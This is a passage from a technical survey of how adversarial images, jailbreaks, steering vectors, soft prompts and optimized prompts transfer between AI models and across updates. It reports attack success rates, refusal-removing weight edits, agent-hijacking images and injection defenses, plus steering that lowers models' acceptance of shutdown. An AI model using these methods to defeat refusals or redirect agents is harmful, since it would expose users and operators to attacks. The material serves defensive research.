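The images in the agent study kept more than 90% of their effect on all six related models, if the transfer tests used roughly the same mix of tasks as the main experiment. The jailbreak images kept between 0% and 62%. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

One difference is the length of the output the attacker needs. On average, only 6 to 16 tokens decided a click, depending on the agent, while a useful answer to a harmful request may run to several paragraphs. Suppose an update lowers the probability of each desired token to 98%. A command of 10 tokens would still come out intact about 82% of the time, but a fixed answer of 100 tokens would do so only about 13% of the time. This example exaggerates the effect of length, because a jailbreak doesn't need any particular wording.

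Han and colleagues tested the effect of output length only on source models. Images optimized for the agent's full response, which averaged 88 tokens, succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 91.9% for images optimized for a shorter output. It is therefore still a guess that images optimized for shorter outputs are more likely to keep working after a model is updated.

Shared vision encoders are another possible explanation. Han and colleagues point out that related models largely share their encoders and the steps that prepare a picture for them. The earlier study did test the encoder, and sharing one was not enough. The image lost much or all of its effect after further training, even though all the models in those tests had the same encoder.

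The two searches also differed in how much variation they included. During theirs, Han and colleagues varied the position of the attacker's picture, the products around it and the label on each item. When they tried the finished images on rearranged pages, success fell by only 1.6 to 8.1 percentage points. An older attack optimized on a single screenshot succeeded in at most 20% of trials on familiar pages and at most 5.5% on rearranged ones.

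An image that depends less on its exact surroundings might also depend less on a model's exact weights, but the researchers did not test this. Schaeffer and colleagues tested variation among the source models, which greatly improved transfer when those models were similar to the target.

The success measures are also hard to compare. One study counted clicks, while the other had Claude 3 Opus judge how harmful and useful a whole answer was. This may contribute to the disagreement, because a partly successful jailbreak can earn a low score, while an agent that only slightly prefers the attacker's product counts as a full success. Baselines do not explain the disagreement, since a wide gap remains after subtracting them. Neither study scored the same images both ways.

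The amount of training may also matter. The jailbreak image was optimized on a model that had made one pass over its data, and the last checkpoint had three times as much training. Han and colleagues grouped finished, published models by shared components and did not measure how much their weights differed, so their related models may have been more alike than these checkpoints were.

These differences leave the cause unclear. The agent study is still the better guide to whether an upgrade has removed a known attack on a web agent, because it tested published versions and checked what the browser did.

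### Images that change what a model sees

Other attacks target what a model sees in an image rather than its refusals. For example, an attacker might slightly alter a photograph of a street so that a model describes a dog. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduced M-Attack, which does this to closed models. Its search uses several open vision encoders, which place pictures with similar content close together. M-Attack alters the original picture until the encoders place parts of it near a second picture that the attacker has chosen. The search does not use a complete vision-language model.

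The researchers tested 100 altered images on the closed models of early 2025. The attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, 94% on o1 and 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An older single-encoder attack succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-4o, so chance agreement explains little of these results.

The definition of success was generous, however. The closed model described both the altered picture and the attacker's chosen picture, and a judge model scored how similar the descriptions were. Any score above 0.3 counted as a success. Li and colleagues also listed keywords for each chosen picture, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". On GPT-4o, 82% of descriptions contained at least one keyword, but only 13% contained all of them.

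Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, improved the search and tested it on newer models. They found that successive steps of M-Attack changed the picture in almost unrelated directions, so their version, M-Attack-V2, averages over several parts of the picture at each step. The table gives success rates in percent on 100 pictures. The last column is the share of descriptions under M-Attack-V2 that contained every keyword.

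| Closed model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2 with two more source models | Every keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 73 | 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 75 | 16 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 83 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | 99 | 48 |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 99 | 47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 99 | 35 |

The paper's figures for the GPT-6 models are inconsistent. Different parts of the paper report that M-Attack-V2 succeeded on GPT-6 Luna in 58%, 72% and 76% of trials, with what appear to be the same settings. A larger test with 1,000 pictures is more reliable, and its success rates were 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 61% on GPT-6 Luna, 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% on Grok 4.7.

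The attack also depends on how much each pixel may change. When the researchers cut that limit to a quarter of its original size, the success rate on the GPT-6 models fell to 20% or less. At the full limit, people who knew that some pictures had been altered picked out 42% of the altered ones.

Newer models are not consistently harder to fool, so a company can't assume that upgrading its model will make it more reliable against adversarial images. M-Attack-V2 succeeded in 100% of trials on GPT-5 at its lowest reasoning setting, but in only 60% on GPT-6 Astra. On Anthropic's models, its success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A different judge model scored the older results, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

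More reasoning did not help much either. Adversarial images fooled OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of a picture as it reasons, 98% of the time. In some cases o3 detected something odd about the picture, examined it more closely and still gave an answer close to what the attacker wanted.

Attackers also don't always need to make new pictures for a new model. Zhao and colleagues tested pictures already published by the developers of FOA-Attack, a related method. Without any further search, these succeeded on 91% of trials on Grok 4.7 and 78% on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but on only 24% to 36% on the three GPT-6 models. The search had relied on open encoders rather than any particular closed model, so retiring a single source model would not end the attack.

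### Changing what a model sees and controlling what it does

These pictures transfer even though each closed model presumably has its own way of passing image information to its language model. This is probably because the attack uses that connection for its normal purpose. Developers train a model to report what a picture shows, so if its encoder represents a picture of a street as a dog, the model reports a dog, as it would for a real photograph of one. A jailbreak image, however, has to produce an effect that no ordinary picture has, and that effect may depend on the details of one model's projector and language model.

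The models may partly be recognizing a faint second picture in adversarial images, much as language models can respond to readable hints in an otherwise meaningless string. As some evidence for this, Li and colleagues found that the changes left by failed attacks tended to resemble uniform noise, while Zhao and colleagues noticed clearer shapes from the attacker's chosen picture in successful attacks.

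In *Answer It or Not?*, Bai, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of effect with the same images. To protect people's privacy, they altered photographs so that a model would answer "Unknown" to questions about private details, such as the number on a driver's license, but still answer ordinary questions about the scene. On the source model, BLIP-2, 93.0% of answers to the private questions became "Unknown".

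On InstructBLIP, the photographs changed the answers to private questions 53.8% of the time, but changed them to "Unknown" only 9.6% of the time. Of five standard techniques for improving transfer, the best raised the rate of "Unknown" answers to 17.3%, and three others lowered it. Compared with their effect on the original model, the photographs were more than half as effective at changing an answer but only about a tenth as effective at making it "Unknown". Someone who relied on such a photograph for privacy would have little reason to expect a different model to refuse as intended.

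The 53.8% probably overstates how much the model's perception changed, because any difference in wording counted as a change. When Bai and colleagues rotated or brightened the photographs, every answer counted as changed. The differences between target models are more informative. Private answers changed 53.8% of the time on InstructBLIP and 37.3% on MiniGPT-4, but only 10.4% on LLaVA 1.5. InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 use the same type of vision encoder as the released versions of BLIP-2, while LLaVA 1.5 uses a different type. A shared encoder may help an image disrupt a model's perception, even though it did not help jailbreak images transfer.

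Changing how a model describes a page doesn't necessarily change its actions, even on the source model. Han and colleagues compared their attack with an adapted version of an older one, which targets the text an agent produces before it acts, such as a caption or a reason for its choice. The adapted attack led agents to click the attacker's product in only 9% to 16% of trials, depending on the agent. The rate may be low partly because the attack sometimes failed to change the text.

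Changing how a model describes an image can still cause harm when software acts directly on the description, for example by filtering pictures or sorting products. Zhao and colleagues measured only how the closed models described images, so their success rates do not estimate how often an agent built on those models would take the wrong action.

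## Steering images and soft prompts

Steering images and soft prompts are meant to change how a model behaves, whereas the adversarial pictures that transfer best to closed models change what a model recognizes in them. Steering images and soft prompts are both fitted to the internal representations of particular models. Developers have proposed both as defenses, so they need to know whether an image or set of vectors made for one model will work on the next.

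### Making a steering image

Balakrishnan and Phute begin with pairs of answers that show a behavior and its opposite, such as refusing a request and complying with it. They run the model on both answers and subtract one set of activations from the other at the point where the answers diverge. The average difference over many pairs is the steering vector.

They then give the model a neutral gray picture and a text prompt, and add the steering vector to the activations this produces. The sum is the target. Finally, they search for a picture that brings the activations close to the target with no vector added. When one image has to work on several models, the search looks for the picture $x$ that minimizes

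$$\sum_{k,\,j,\,\ell}\big\|h_{k\ell}(x,p_{kj})-t_{kj\ell}\big\|^2 \quad\text{with}\quad t_{kj\ell}=h_{k\ell}(x_0,p_{kj})+\lambda v_{k\ell}$$

- $x$ is the candidate picture and $x_0$ the neutral one. The researchers put no limit on how far the two may differ.
- $p_{kj}$ is text prompt number $j$ for model $k$. Using several prompts helps the image work whatever the user asks.
- $h_{k\ell}$ stands for the activations of model $k$ at layer $\ell$. The sum covers only the layers that the search tries to match.
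- $v_{k\ell}$ is the steering vector for that model and layer. The number $\lambda$ sets its strength, and the sign of $\lambda$ decides whether the image encourages the behavior or suppresses it.
- $t_{kj\ell}$ is the target. The squared double bars add up the squared differences between the candidate's activations and the target.

Each model has its own steering vectors, and the formula doesn't compare activations between models. The models share only the image, so one image can work on two models whose internal representations are unrelated.

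### One image for two models

Balakrishnan and Phute first made images for one model at a time, with a method called VISOR. Its successor, VISOR++, also searches for one image that works on two models. The two models were LLaVA-1.5 and IDEFICS2, which have different vision encoders and language models. LLaVA-1.5 converts a picture into 576 vectors for its language model, while IDEFICS2 converts it into 64.

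The researchers used two-answer questions to test three behaviors: refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and survival instinct (whether the model accepts or resists a command such as shutting down). The score is the probability of refusing, agreeing or accepting the command, divided by the combined probability of both answers and averaged over the questions. The table shows the scores when the researchers tried to lower them.

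| Behavior | Model | No steering | System prompt | Steering vector | Image for this model | Shared image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.643 | 0.698 | 0.334 | 0.417 | 0.353 |
| Refusal | IDEFICS2 | 0.520 | 0.565 | 0.300 | 0.231 | 0.290 |
| Accepting shutdown | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.523 | 0.498 | 0.410 | 0.372 | 0.365 |
| Accepting shutdown | IDEFICS2 | 0.456 | 0.416 | 0.313 | 0.344 | 0.370 |
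| Sycophancy | LLaVA-1.5 | 0.691 | 0.674 | 0.394 | 0.393 | 0.623 |
| Sycophancy | IDEFICS2 | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.367 | 0.394 | 0.581 |

The shared image lowered the refusal score about as much as each model's own steering vector did. On sycophancy, it had only 23% of the vector's effect on LLaVA-1.5 and 45% on IDEFICS2, but the sycophancy image was still improving when the researchers stopped optimizing it.

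System prompts barely lowered any score, and a prompt meant to reduce refusal slightly increased it. But they worked well for raising scores, which matters more to a defender. A system prompt raised LLaVA-1.5's refusal score to 0.824, while the shared image raised it to 0.799. On IDEFICS2 the image did better, with 0.909 against 0.832 for the prompt. A developer who wants a model to refuse more may therefore gain little by using an image instead of a written instruction, and the instruction is easier to move to a new model.

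The images did not measurably reduce the models' general knowledge. On about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, LLaVA-1.5 averaged 49.2% with the shared images and 49.1% with a random picture. IDEFICS2 averaged 48.6% and 48.5%, respectively. MMLU does not measure whether an image that strengthens refusal also makes a model turn down harmless requests.

### Seven models outside the search

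Balakrishnan and Phute then tried the shared images on seven models they had not used in the search. The table covers the images meant to lower a score and shows how much each one changed it compared with a random picture. For the three closed models, the score is the share of answers that showed the behavior, because the researchers could not read the probabilities.

| Model | Refusal | Accepting shutdown | Sycophancy |
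|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | −0.027 | −0.028 | −0.026 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | −0.048 | −0.013 | +0.022 |
| LLaVA-Llama-3 8B | −0.027 | −0.053 | −0.019 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | −0.007 | −0.021 | 0.000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.000 | −0.016 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.007 | −0.076 | −0.070 |
| GPT-4V | −0.026 | −0.015 | −0.030 |

The refusal image lowered LLaVA-1.5's refusal score from 0.643 to 0.353, a drop of 0.29. On LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the same series, it lowered the score by only 0.027, so it retained about 9% of its effect (0.027/0.29). LLaVA-NeXT started at 0.879 and had more room to fall, so a low starting score can't explain the smaller drop. Across all seven models, the refusal score fell by an average of only 0.02.

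Some of the larger changes may be noise. The sycophancy test had 50 questions, and a share $p$ measured on $n$ questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.46\times 0.54}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

GPT-4 Turbo's drop of 0.070 in sycophancy is thus about one standard error. Its drop of 0.076 in accepting shutdown is better supported, because that test had 300 questions. If the two measurements were independent, that drop would be about two standard errors. But one result of that size among 21 comparisons would not be surprising.

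The changes were small, but 17 of the 21 scores fell as intended and only one rose, which suggests a slight but real effect, although the same three images produced all the results. Images meant to raise the scores worked less well. Among the unseen models, they consistently raised scores only for the two GPT-4 models, so a company that made an image to strengthen refusal could not count on it after changing models.

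### Steering after an update

Balakrishnan and Phute did not fine-tune either source model or try their images on a later checkpoint. A steering image keeps working after an update only if it still produces roughly the planned activations and those activations still change the behavior. Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that the activations might still change the behavior, since activations stayed closely aligned across their 13 lightly fine-tuned Llama models. It is more doubtful that the image would still produce the planned activations, because the jailbreak images that Schaeffer and colleagues tested lost most of their effect on later checkpoints of the source model.

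Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested a related form of steering that involves no image. They built the change into the model's weights and then fine-tuned the model. To suppress refusal, they replaced each weight matrix $W$ that writes to the model's main stream of activations with

$$W' = W - a\,dd^{\top}W$$

Here $d$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. Setting $a = 1$ removes the matrix's output along $d$, while a smaller $a$ only weakens it. The researchers edited five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters this way. In a second experiment, they strengthened a direction linked to short answers.

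The edit cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. After supervised fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset, the rate rose to 61%, although only about 0.1% of the examples contained refusals. After reinforcement learning with a reward model on another dataset, the rate was 7%. By the researchers' measure, the edit kept an average of 31% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning, with individual models ranging from −4% to 56%, and 98% after reinforcement learning. Because the datasets and settings differed, Glass and colleagues caution against treating these results as a comparison of the two training methods.

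Fine-tuning restored at most 0.79% of what the researchers had removed along the refusal direction, so the models had learned to refuse again in some other way. A developer therefore can't confirm that steering still works by checking that the edit is still in the weights.

These percentages use the original model, before any steering or fine-tuning, as the baseline, but the retention formula requires a model that had the same fine-tuning without steering. In the experiment on short answers, steered models averaged 60.7 tokens before reinforcement learning and 59.4 after it, which gives a retention of 103% against the original model. The same training also shortened unsteered models' answers, from 107.8 tokens to 95.9. With the fine-tuned, unsteered models as the baseline, retention is (95.9 − 59.4)/(107.8 − 60.7), or about 77%.

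The loss of refusal steering may also be a poor predictor of whether steering images stop working, because the edit was in place throughout fine-tuning and the model could learn to compensate for it. The model has no such opportunity with an image or a separate steering vector, which is absent during training.

### Soft prompts as a defense

Chen and colleagues trained DefensiveTokens to protect against prompt injection, using a separate set of five vectors for each of four models: Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon3 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The tokens do not protect against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker.

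On the largest test, with 31,000 examples, hand-written injections succeeded an average of 0.24% of the time with the vectors in place. Three defenses that add readable text to the prompt left the rate above 11%, while retraining the model brought it to between 0.20% and 0.51%. The vectors had almost no effect on the quality of ordinary answers. Averaged over the four models, a judge preferred their answers to a reference model's about 29.7% of the time, with or without the vectors.

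Optimized injections were harder to stop. When an attacker who knew the vectors ran GCG against the defended model, the attack succeeded 48.8% of the time on average, down from 95.2% without the defense. The success rate against defended models ranged from 24.6% on Llama 3.1 to 73.6% on Qwen2.5, so even freshly trained vectors protect some models much better than others.

The number of vectors needed also varies by model. A single vector reduced the success rate of simple injections to below 1% on both Llama models, but left it at 39% on Qwen2.5 and 70% on Falcon3. With five vectors, the rate was below 5% on all four models. A developer who retrains the vectors for a new model may therefore have to choose again how many to use.

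Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 would be a good pair for testing whether vectors still work after an upgrade, because both accept vectors of 4,096 numbers. Chen and colleagues trained a separate set of defensive vectors for each model instead of trying the Llama 3 set on Llama 3.1. Gupta and colleagues found that attack vectors often kept working when moved between lightly fine-tuned Llama models, which suggests that defensive vectors might too.

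But a defense has to keep more of its effect than an attack does. An attack that kept 90% of its effect would still be nearly as dangerous. On Llama 3.1, the vectors cut the success rate of injections in the largest test from 26.6% to 0.19%. If an update left the vectors with 90% of that effect, injections would succeed about 2.8% of the time, roughly 15 times as often as before the update.

### Learned maps for steering vectors

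Instead of optimizing again, a developer can try to translate the old vector into the new model's internal code. The two-stage network from the discussion of transfer shows why this could work. If the target represents an input as $\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and reads it with weights $\tilde w = Q^{\top}w$, then adding $\delta$ directly has the wrong effect. Adding $Q^{-1}\delta$ has the right one:

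$$\tilde w\cdot Q^{-1}\delta = w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\delta = w\cdot\delta$$

The same matrix translates both the vector and ordinary activations, so a developer can estimate it by running both models on the same harmless texts, without any examples of the behavior.

Real models are not exact translations of each other, so researchers look for the best approximate map. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, chose a matrix $A$ and an offset $b$ to minimize the average error

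$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|A\,h_S(x)+b-h_T(x)\big\|$$

where $h_S$ and $h_T$ are the activations of the source and target at one chosen layer each. They fitted the map between two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, on ten million tokens of text. A steering vector made on the small model to remove refusal then worked about as well on the large one as a vector made there. The reverse direction also worked. The comparison used only 15 answers at each steering strength, so it could have missed a moderate loss.

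Bello and colleagues expect such maps to exist between models that share a tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, and have similar designs and training data. Even then, the evidence is mixed. They note that Oozeer and colleagues, working at about the same time, had mixed or negative results with this simple kind of map and mainly used a more flexible neural network. Oozeer and colleagues also trained their map on the data they had used to make the steering vectors.

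Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, needed far less data. They studied harmful tool calls, in which a model proposes an action such as screening out job applicants from poor neighborhoods. They found a direction linked to such calls in a small model and mapped it to a larger model of the same family. Fitting each map took 1,024 harmless inputs, plus 512 to choose its settings.

Subtracting the mapped direction reduced the rate of harmful calls by 7.65 percentage points on Ministral 3 14B, from about 19%, and by 35.15 points on Llama 3.1 70B, from about 48%. The original directions had reduced it by 6.01 and 26.51 points on the respective smaller source models, so retention was above 100% for both pairs. However, the researchers chose the steering strength separately for each model. Accuracy on ordinary tool tasks fell by less than one point.

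Two findings make these results less certain. When other models judged the Llama answers, the reduction ranged from 12 to 39 points. In a test of whether adding the mapped direction would increase harmful calls, it raised them by 27.5 points on Llama 3.1 70B, but a control direction built from shuffled labels raised them by 46.5. Random directions had almost no effect. Some of the effect may therefore come from pushing the model along any direction in which its activations commonly vary, even one that doesn't represent harmful calls.

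A map can also connect models from different families. In *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) used a small Gemma model as a reference, with a set of internal features already labeled with concepts such as "chess" or "dreams". They fitted maps to GPT-2 and to models from the Qwen, Ministral and Llama families, using 500,000 text samples for each. Because the models divide text into tokens differently, they compared the strongest activation over each passage instead of matching token by token.

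Puri and colleagues compared five kinds of map, and one restricted to rotations and reflections did best. This fits the idea that separate models may represent similar content in ways that differ by a rotation. With these maps, they steered a Llama model's writing toward themes chosen in the Gemma model. Changing a text's topic is a looser goal than making a model refuse reliably, so this success doesn't establish that a safety vector would transfer between model families as well.

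### Learned maps for soft prompts

Early attempts to translate soft prompts between models required much of the work they were meant to save. One method in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2021) trained a network to turn a source model's prompt into the matching prompt for the target model. Training the network required prompts already tuned on the target model.

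Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, avoided this by using words that both models know. They described each learned vector $v$ by its cosine similarity to the embeddings $a_1,\dots,a_k$ of $k$ shared tokens:

$$r(v) = \big(\cos(v,a_1),\dots,\cos(v,a_k)\big)$$

They then searched for a vector in the target model whose list of similarities to the same tokens was nearly identical. The method used 8,192 shared tokens and no task examples. It also worked between models of different widths, because the list has the same length in both.

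The researchers tested it on older language models from the BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT families, using 41 kinds of factual question, such as where a person was born. When vectors were copied without translation, the models answered between 0.1% and 6.3% of questions correctly. The table gives accuracy in percent for prompts translated from RoBERTa base, where the original prompt scored 46.2%.

| Target | Hand-written prompt | Translated soft prompt | Soft prompt tuned on the target | Translated as share of tuned |
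|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 30.6 | 31.3 | 50.6 | 62 |
| BERT large | 32.2 | 27.5 | 52.0 | 53 |
| RoBERTa large | 23.6 | 25.1 | 41.1 | 61 |
| ALBERT base | 18.6 | 26.1 | 43.0 | 61 |
| ALBERT large | 24.4 | 24.7 | 43.8 | 56 |

Random vectors scored zero, so the translated prompts retained 53% to 68% of their effect on the source model. On most targets, that was only about as good as a hand-written prompt. Transfer also depended heavily on the source model. Prompts from RoBERTa large scored less than 13% on every other model, possibly because a larger model allows many solutions to the same task and the search finds one specific to that model. Combining prompts from BERT base and RoBERTa base raised accuracy on the two ALBERT models by one or two points.

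This method would probably need changes before it could transfer a defense like DefensiveTokens to another model. Wu, Wu and Mou rescale each translated vector to the typical size of the target model's word embeddings. On Llama 3.1, DefensiveTokens are more than 100 times as large as ordinary embeddings, measured by the sum of each vector's absolute values. Chen and colleagues suspect that this larger range is part of why the vectors outperform readable text, and rescaling would remove it.

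Lester, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Retraining by Recycling Parameter-Efficient Prompts*, converted old soft prompts for use on an updated model without task data, matched pairs of prompts or further training on the target. With the best settings, 88.9% of the converted prompts beat the baselines, though this figure doesn't measure how much of their original effect remained. The researchers reported that there was still considerable room for improvement.

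All the maps for steering vectors require activations from both models, and the soft-prompt methods require at least both models' embeddings. A developer therefore has to keep a copy of the old model or record the required data before losing access to it. Customers of a closed service usually can't do either, so they have to rely on inputs they can send as ordinary text or pictures.

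## Readable prompts found by automatic search

For most customers of a closed service, an optimized input is a prompt in ordinary language. A program such as GEPA has a language model rewrite the prompt and keeps the revisions that score best. Because the program selects only on score, the final prompt may work because of its meaning or for some other reason. A prompt that works because of its meaning should transfer better than a nonsense string, since other capable models should understand it too.

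### A detection prompt on four models

The clearest defensive test comes from AEGIS, a system Liu and colleagues built for automated grading. It scores each detection prompt with equal weight on catching attacks and passing honest essays.

In one example, the prompt began as a short request to look for off-topic content. After eight rounds of the search, it covered many kinds of manipulation, such as indirect appeals and conditional requests, and told the model to report an injection whenever it was unsure.

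Liu and colleagues ran this search on GPT-4.1 mini, then tested the resulting prompts unchanged on three other models. They used 143 student essays that had received full marks in a real university course because of hidden instructions. The first two columns give the percentage of these attacks that each model caught, and the other columns are calculated from those two.

| Model | First prompt | Final prompt | Gain in points | Retention | Share of possible gain |
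|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini (source) | 8 | 84 | 76 | 100 | 83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 98 | 36 | 47 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4 | 39 | 35 | 46 | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1 | 15 | 14 | 18 | 14 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash has the highest final score, 98%, but it caught 62% of attacks even with the crude first prompt. The search added 36 points on that model, about the same as the 35 it added on Flash-Lite, which finished at 39%. The retention measure slightly disadvantages Gemini 2.5 Flash, because that model had only 38 points left to gain.

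Limited ability explains only part of the two smaller models' poor scores. Liu and colleagues also ran the search directly on both models. After four rounds, Flash-Lite caught 89% of attacks with its own prompt but only 21% with the GPT-4.1 mini prompt from the same round. It could do the task, but the other model's wording didn't suit it. GPT-4.1 nano caught 34% with its own prompt and 7% with the carried-over one, so both limited ability and unsuitable wording lowered its score. On each model, the carried-over prompt produced about a fifth of the gain from a new search. GPT-4.1 nano did not benefit from belonging to the same family as GPT-4.1 mini.

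Part of this gap reflects how readily the models flagged essays. With the carried-over prompt, the two small models passed essentially all of the 100 honest essays, while Flash-Lite's own prompt wrongly flagged 19% of them. The instruction to report doubtful cases seems to have had little effect on the small models. The larger Gemini model flagged too many honest essays at first. After two rounds, it caught 90% of attacks but flagged 49% of the honest essays, compared with 12% on the source model. (The paper labels the model Gemini 2.0 Flash in its table of honest essays and 2.5 in its table of attacks.) By the eighth round, false alarms had fallen to 8%. Anyone who moves a detection prompt to a new model therefore needs to measure both detections and false alarms again.

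### Task prompts on new models

Agrawal and colleagues tuned GEPA's prompts on Qwen3 8B, a small open model, then used them on GPT-4.1 mini to test whether the prompts transfer. The table shows how many points the prompts added to each model's score.

| Task | Qwen3 8B (source) | Same prompts on GPT-4.1 mini | New search on GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 20.0 | 27.7 | 31.0 |
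| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 17.0 | 8.3 | 5.3 |
| PUPA (keeping private data private) | 11.0 | 11.5 | 15.9 |
| IFBench (following exact instructions) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 4.7 | 3.3 | 10.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 3.3 | 1.1 | 5.9 |
| Average | 9.6 | 9.0 | 12.2 |

Average retention was 94%, and the carried-over prompts achieved about three quarters of the gain from a new search. They also beat prompts that three other optimizers had tuned directly on GPT-4.1 mini, so the quality of the search can matter more than whether it was run on the target model.

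The gains vary widely between tests, however, and HotpotQA alone accounts for about half of the average. In mathematics, the old prompts gave only a third of the gain from a new search on one test and a fifth on the other, and 3.3 points on AIME is one problem out of 30. The old prompts probably work better on HotpotQA because they can explain an unfamiliar procedure that any model can use, such as how to write a follow-up search query. A mathematics problem needs less explaining, so the search has to look for wording that suits one particular model.

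Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, found less transfer in programming. They measured what they call model drifting, the difference between an old prompt's score on the new model and the score of the new model's own best prompt:

$$\Delta = A(M_t,\,p^*_s) - A(M_t,\,p^*_t)$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $M_t$ is the target model, and $p^*_s$ and $p^*_t$ are the best prompts found on the source and the target. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Llama 3.1 70B solved 68.7% with GPT-5's best prompt and 79.5% with its own, which gives a $\Delta$ of −10.8 points. Llama also solved 68.7% with a default prompt, so GPT-5's prompt neither helped nor hurt it, and retention was zero. GPT-5 scored only 2.4 points below its best when given Llama's prompt.

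A test with agents that use a computer's command line gave a similar result. Tuning the prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 15% to 18.75%, or three more tasks out of 80, but OpenAI's o3 scored no higher with the tuned prompt than with the default. Many of the paper's other comparisons start from a default prompt that people wrote, so they provide little evidence about how optimized prompts transfer.

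Wang and colleagues also report losses of up to 50% to 70% on another programming test when prompts move between different sizes of Llama or Qwen. It is unclear whether they compared each small model's score with its score on its own best prompt or with the larger model's score. The second comparison would exaggerate the loss, because a small model usually writes worse code whatever the prompt.

Their remedy resembles the learned maps for steering vectors, except that the map is written in words. They tuned prompts for both models on 54 practice tasks, had GPT-5 describe how the two sets of prompts differed, and then had it rewrite other prompts to reflect those differences. Llama scored 79.9% on HumanEval with a rewritten prompt, about the same as with its own best prompt.

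### Measurements from 2026

In their chess study, Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt from each of seven models and tried it on seven others. Of the 49 combinations, 31 improved on the target's original score, 16 made it worse and two left it unchanged. How much a prompt helped its own model was a poor guide to how it would affect others. The prompt for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite helped its own model most but lowered the scores of five of the seven others. The prompt for Jev 1.13, one of the weakest players, raised the scores of all seven, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It took DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, above the best average from any search on DeepSeek itself.

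Jev chooses from a list of legal moves instead of writing text, so advice about formatting could not have raised its score. The search for Jev's prompts may have had to find advice about chess, which other models could also use. For Flash Lite, the most successful search method produced prompts that were about 78% worked examples. These explanations are guesses, and many of the gains are small. The researchers also selected the prompts on the same 559 puzzles they used to test transfer, which could inflate the gains slightly.

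*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports a less favorable result from 11 models, tested on 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. Prompts tuned on one model lowered the others' accuracy by an average of 1.4 points, and in most combinations accuracy stayed about the same or fell. Moving a prompt from model A to model B also had a different effect from moving one from B to A. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), researchers shortened the examples in prompts as far as they could for each of six models. Most of the shortened prompts still worked on other models, but in one setting the prompt from Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five others. Shortening a prompt this far for one model may remove text that another model needs.

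Even when a set of prompts has a similar average score across models, different prompts may succeed on each one. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (2026) describes readable prompts tuned to make Mistral 7B state falsehoods. On a scale where higher scores mean more falsehoods, the prompts averaged between 60 and 68 on the other models, and on Llama 8B they scored higher than prompts tuned for that model. But the correlation between any two models' scores on the same prompts was only 0.04 to 0.19. Twenty prompts scored at least 80 on all five models, while 33 did so on exactly one. A developer could reuse such a collection to compare models overall, but would miss many of a new model's worst failures.

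### Which parts of a prompt carry over

Some of this variation may depend on what a prompt contains. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that, in a large data-extraction task, instructions about meaning reliably transferred between model families, but rules that enforced an output format and formatting specific to one provider needed adapting.

A choice or order of examples that works well on one model can also work poorly on another. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) describes a 2022 study in which Lu and colleagues tested the same examples in different orders. They ranked the orders on models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.05. One order gave 88.7% accuracy on one size of GPT-2 and 51.6% on another. By contrast, Cheng, Li and colleagues found in *S2LPP* that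 the same prompt templates tended to work best on models of different sizes, consistently enough that a small model could be used to choose templates for a larger one. Both results could hold if clear wording transfers between models better than the order of examples does.

### Readable injections

Attack studies allow a more direct comparison between readable and unreadable inputs. In *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made fluent injections and GCG strings on the same source model, Qwen2.5 7B. They measured readability by perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text less well. Perplexity was 128 for the fluent injections, 99 for human-written injections and 17,464 for the GCG strings. The table gives success rates in percent.

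| Target | GCG strings | Fluent injections before the search | Fluent injections after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (source) | 58.7 | 58.0 | 71.6 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20.7 | 60.6 | 64.8 |
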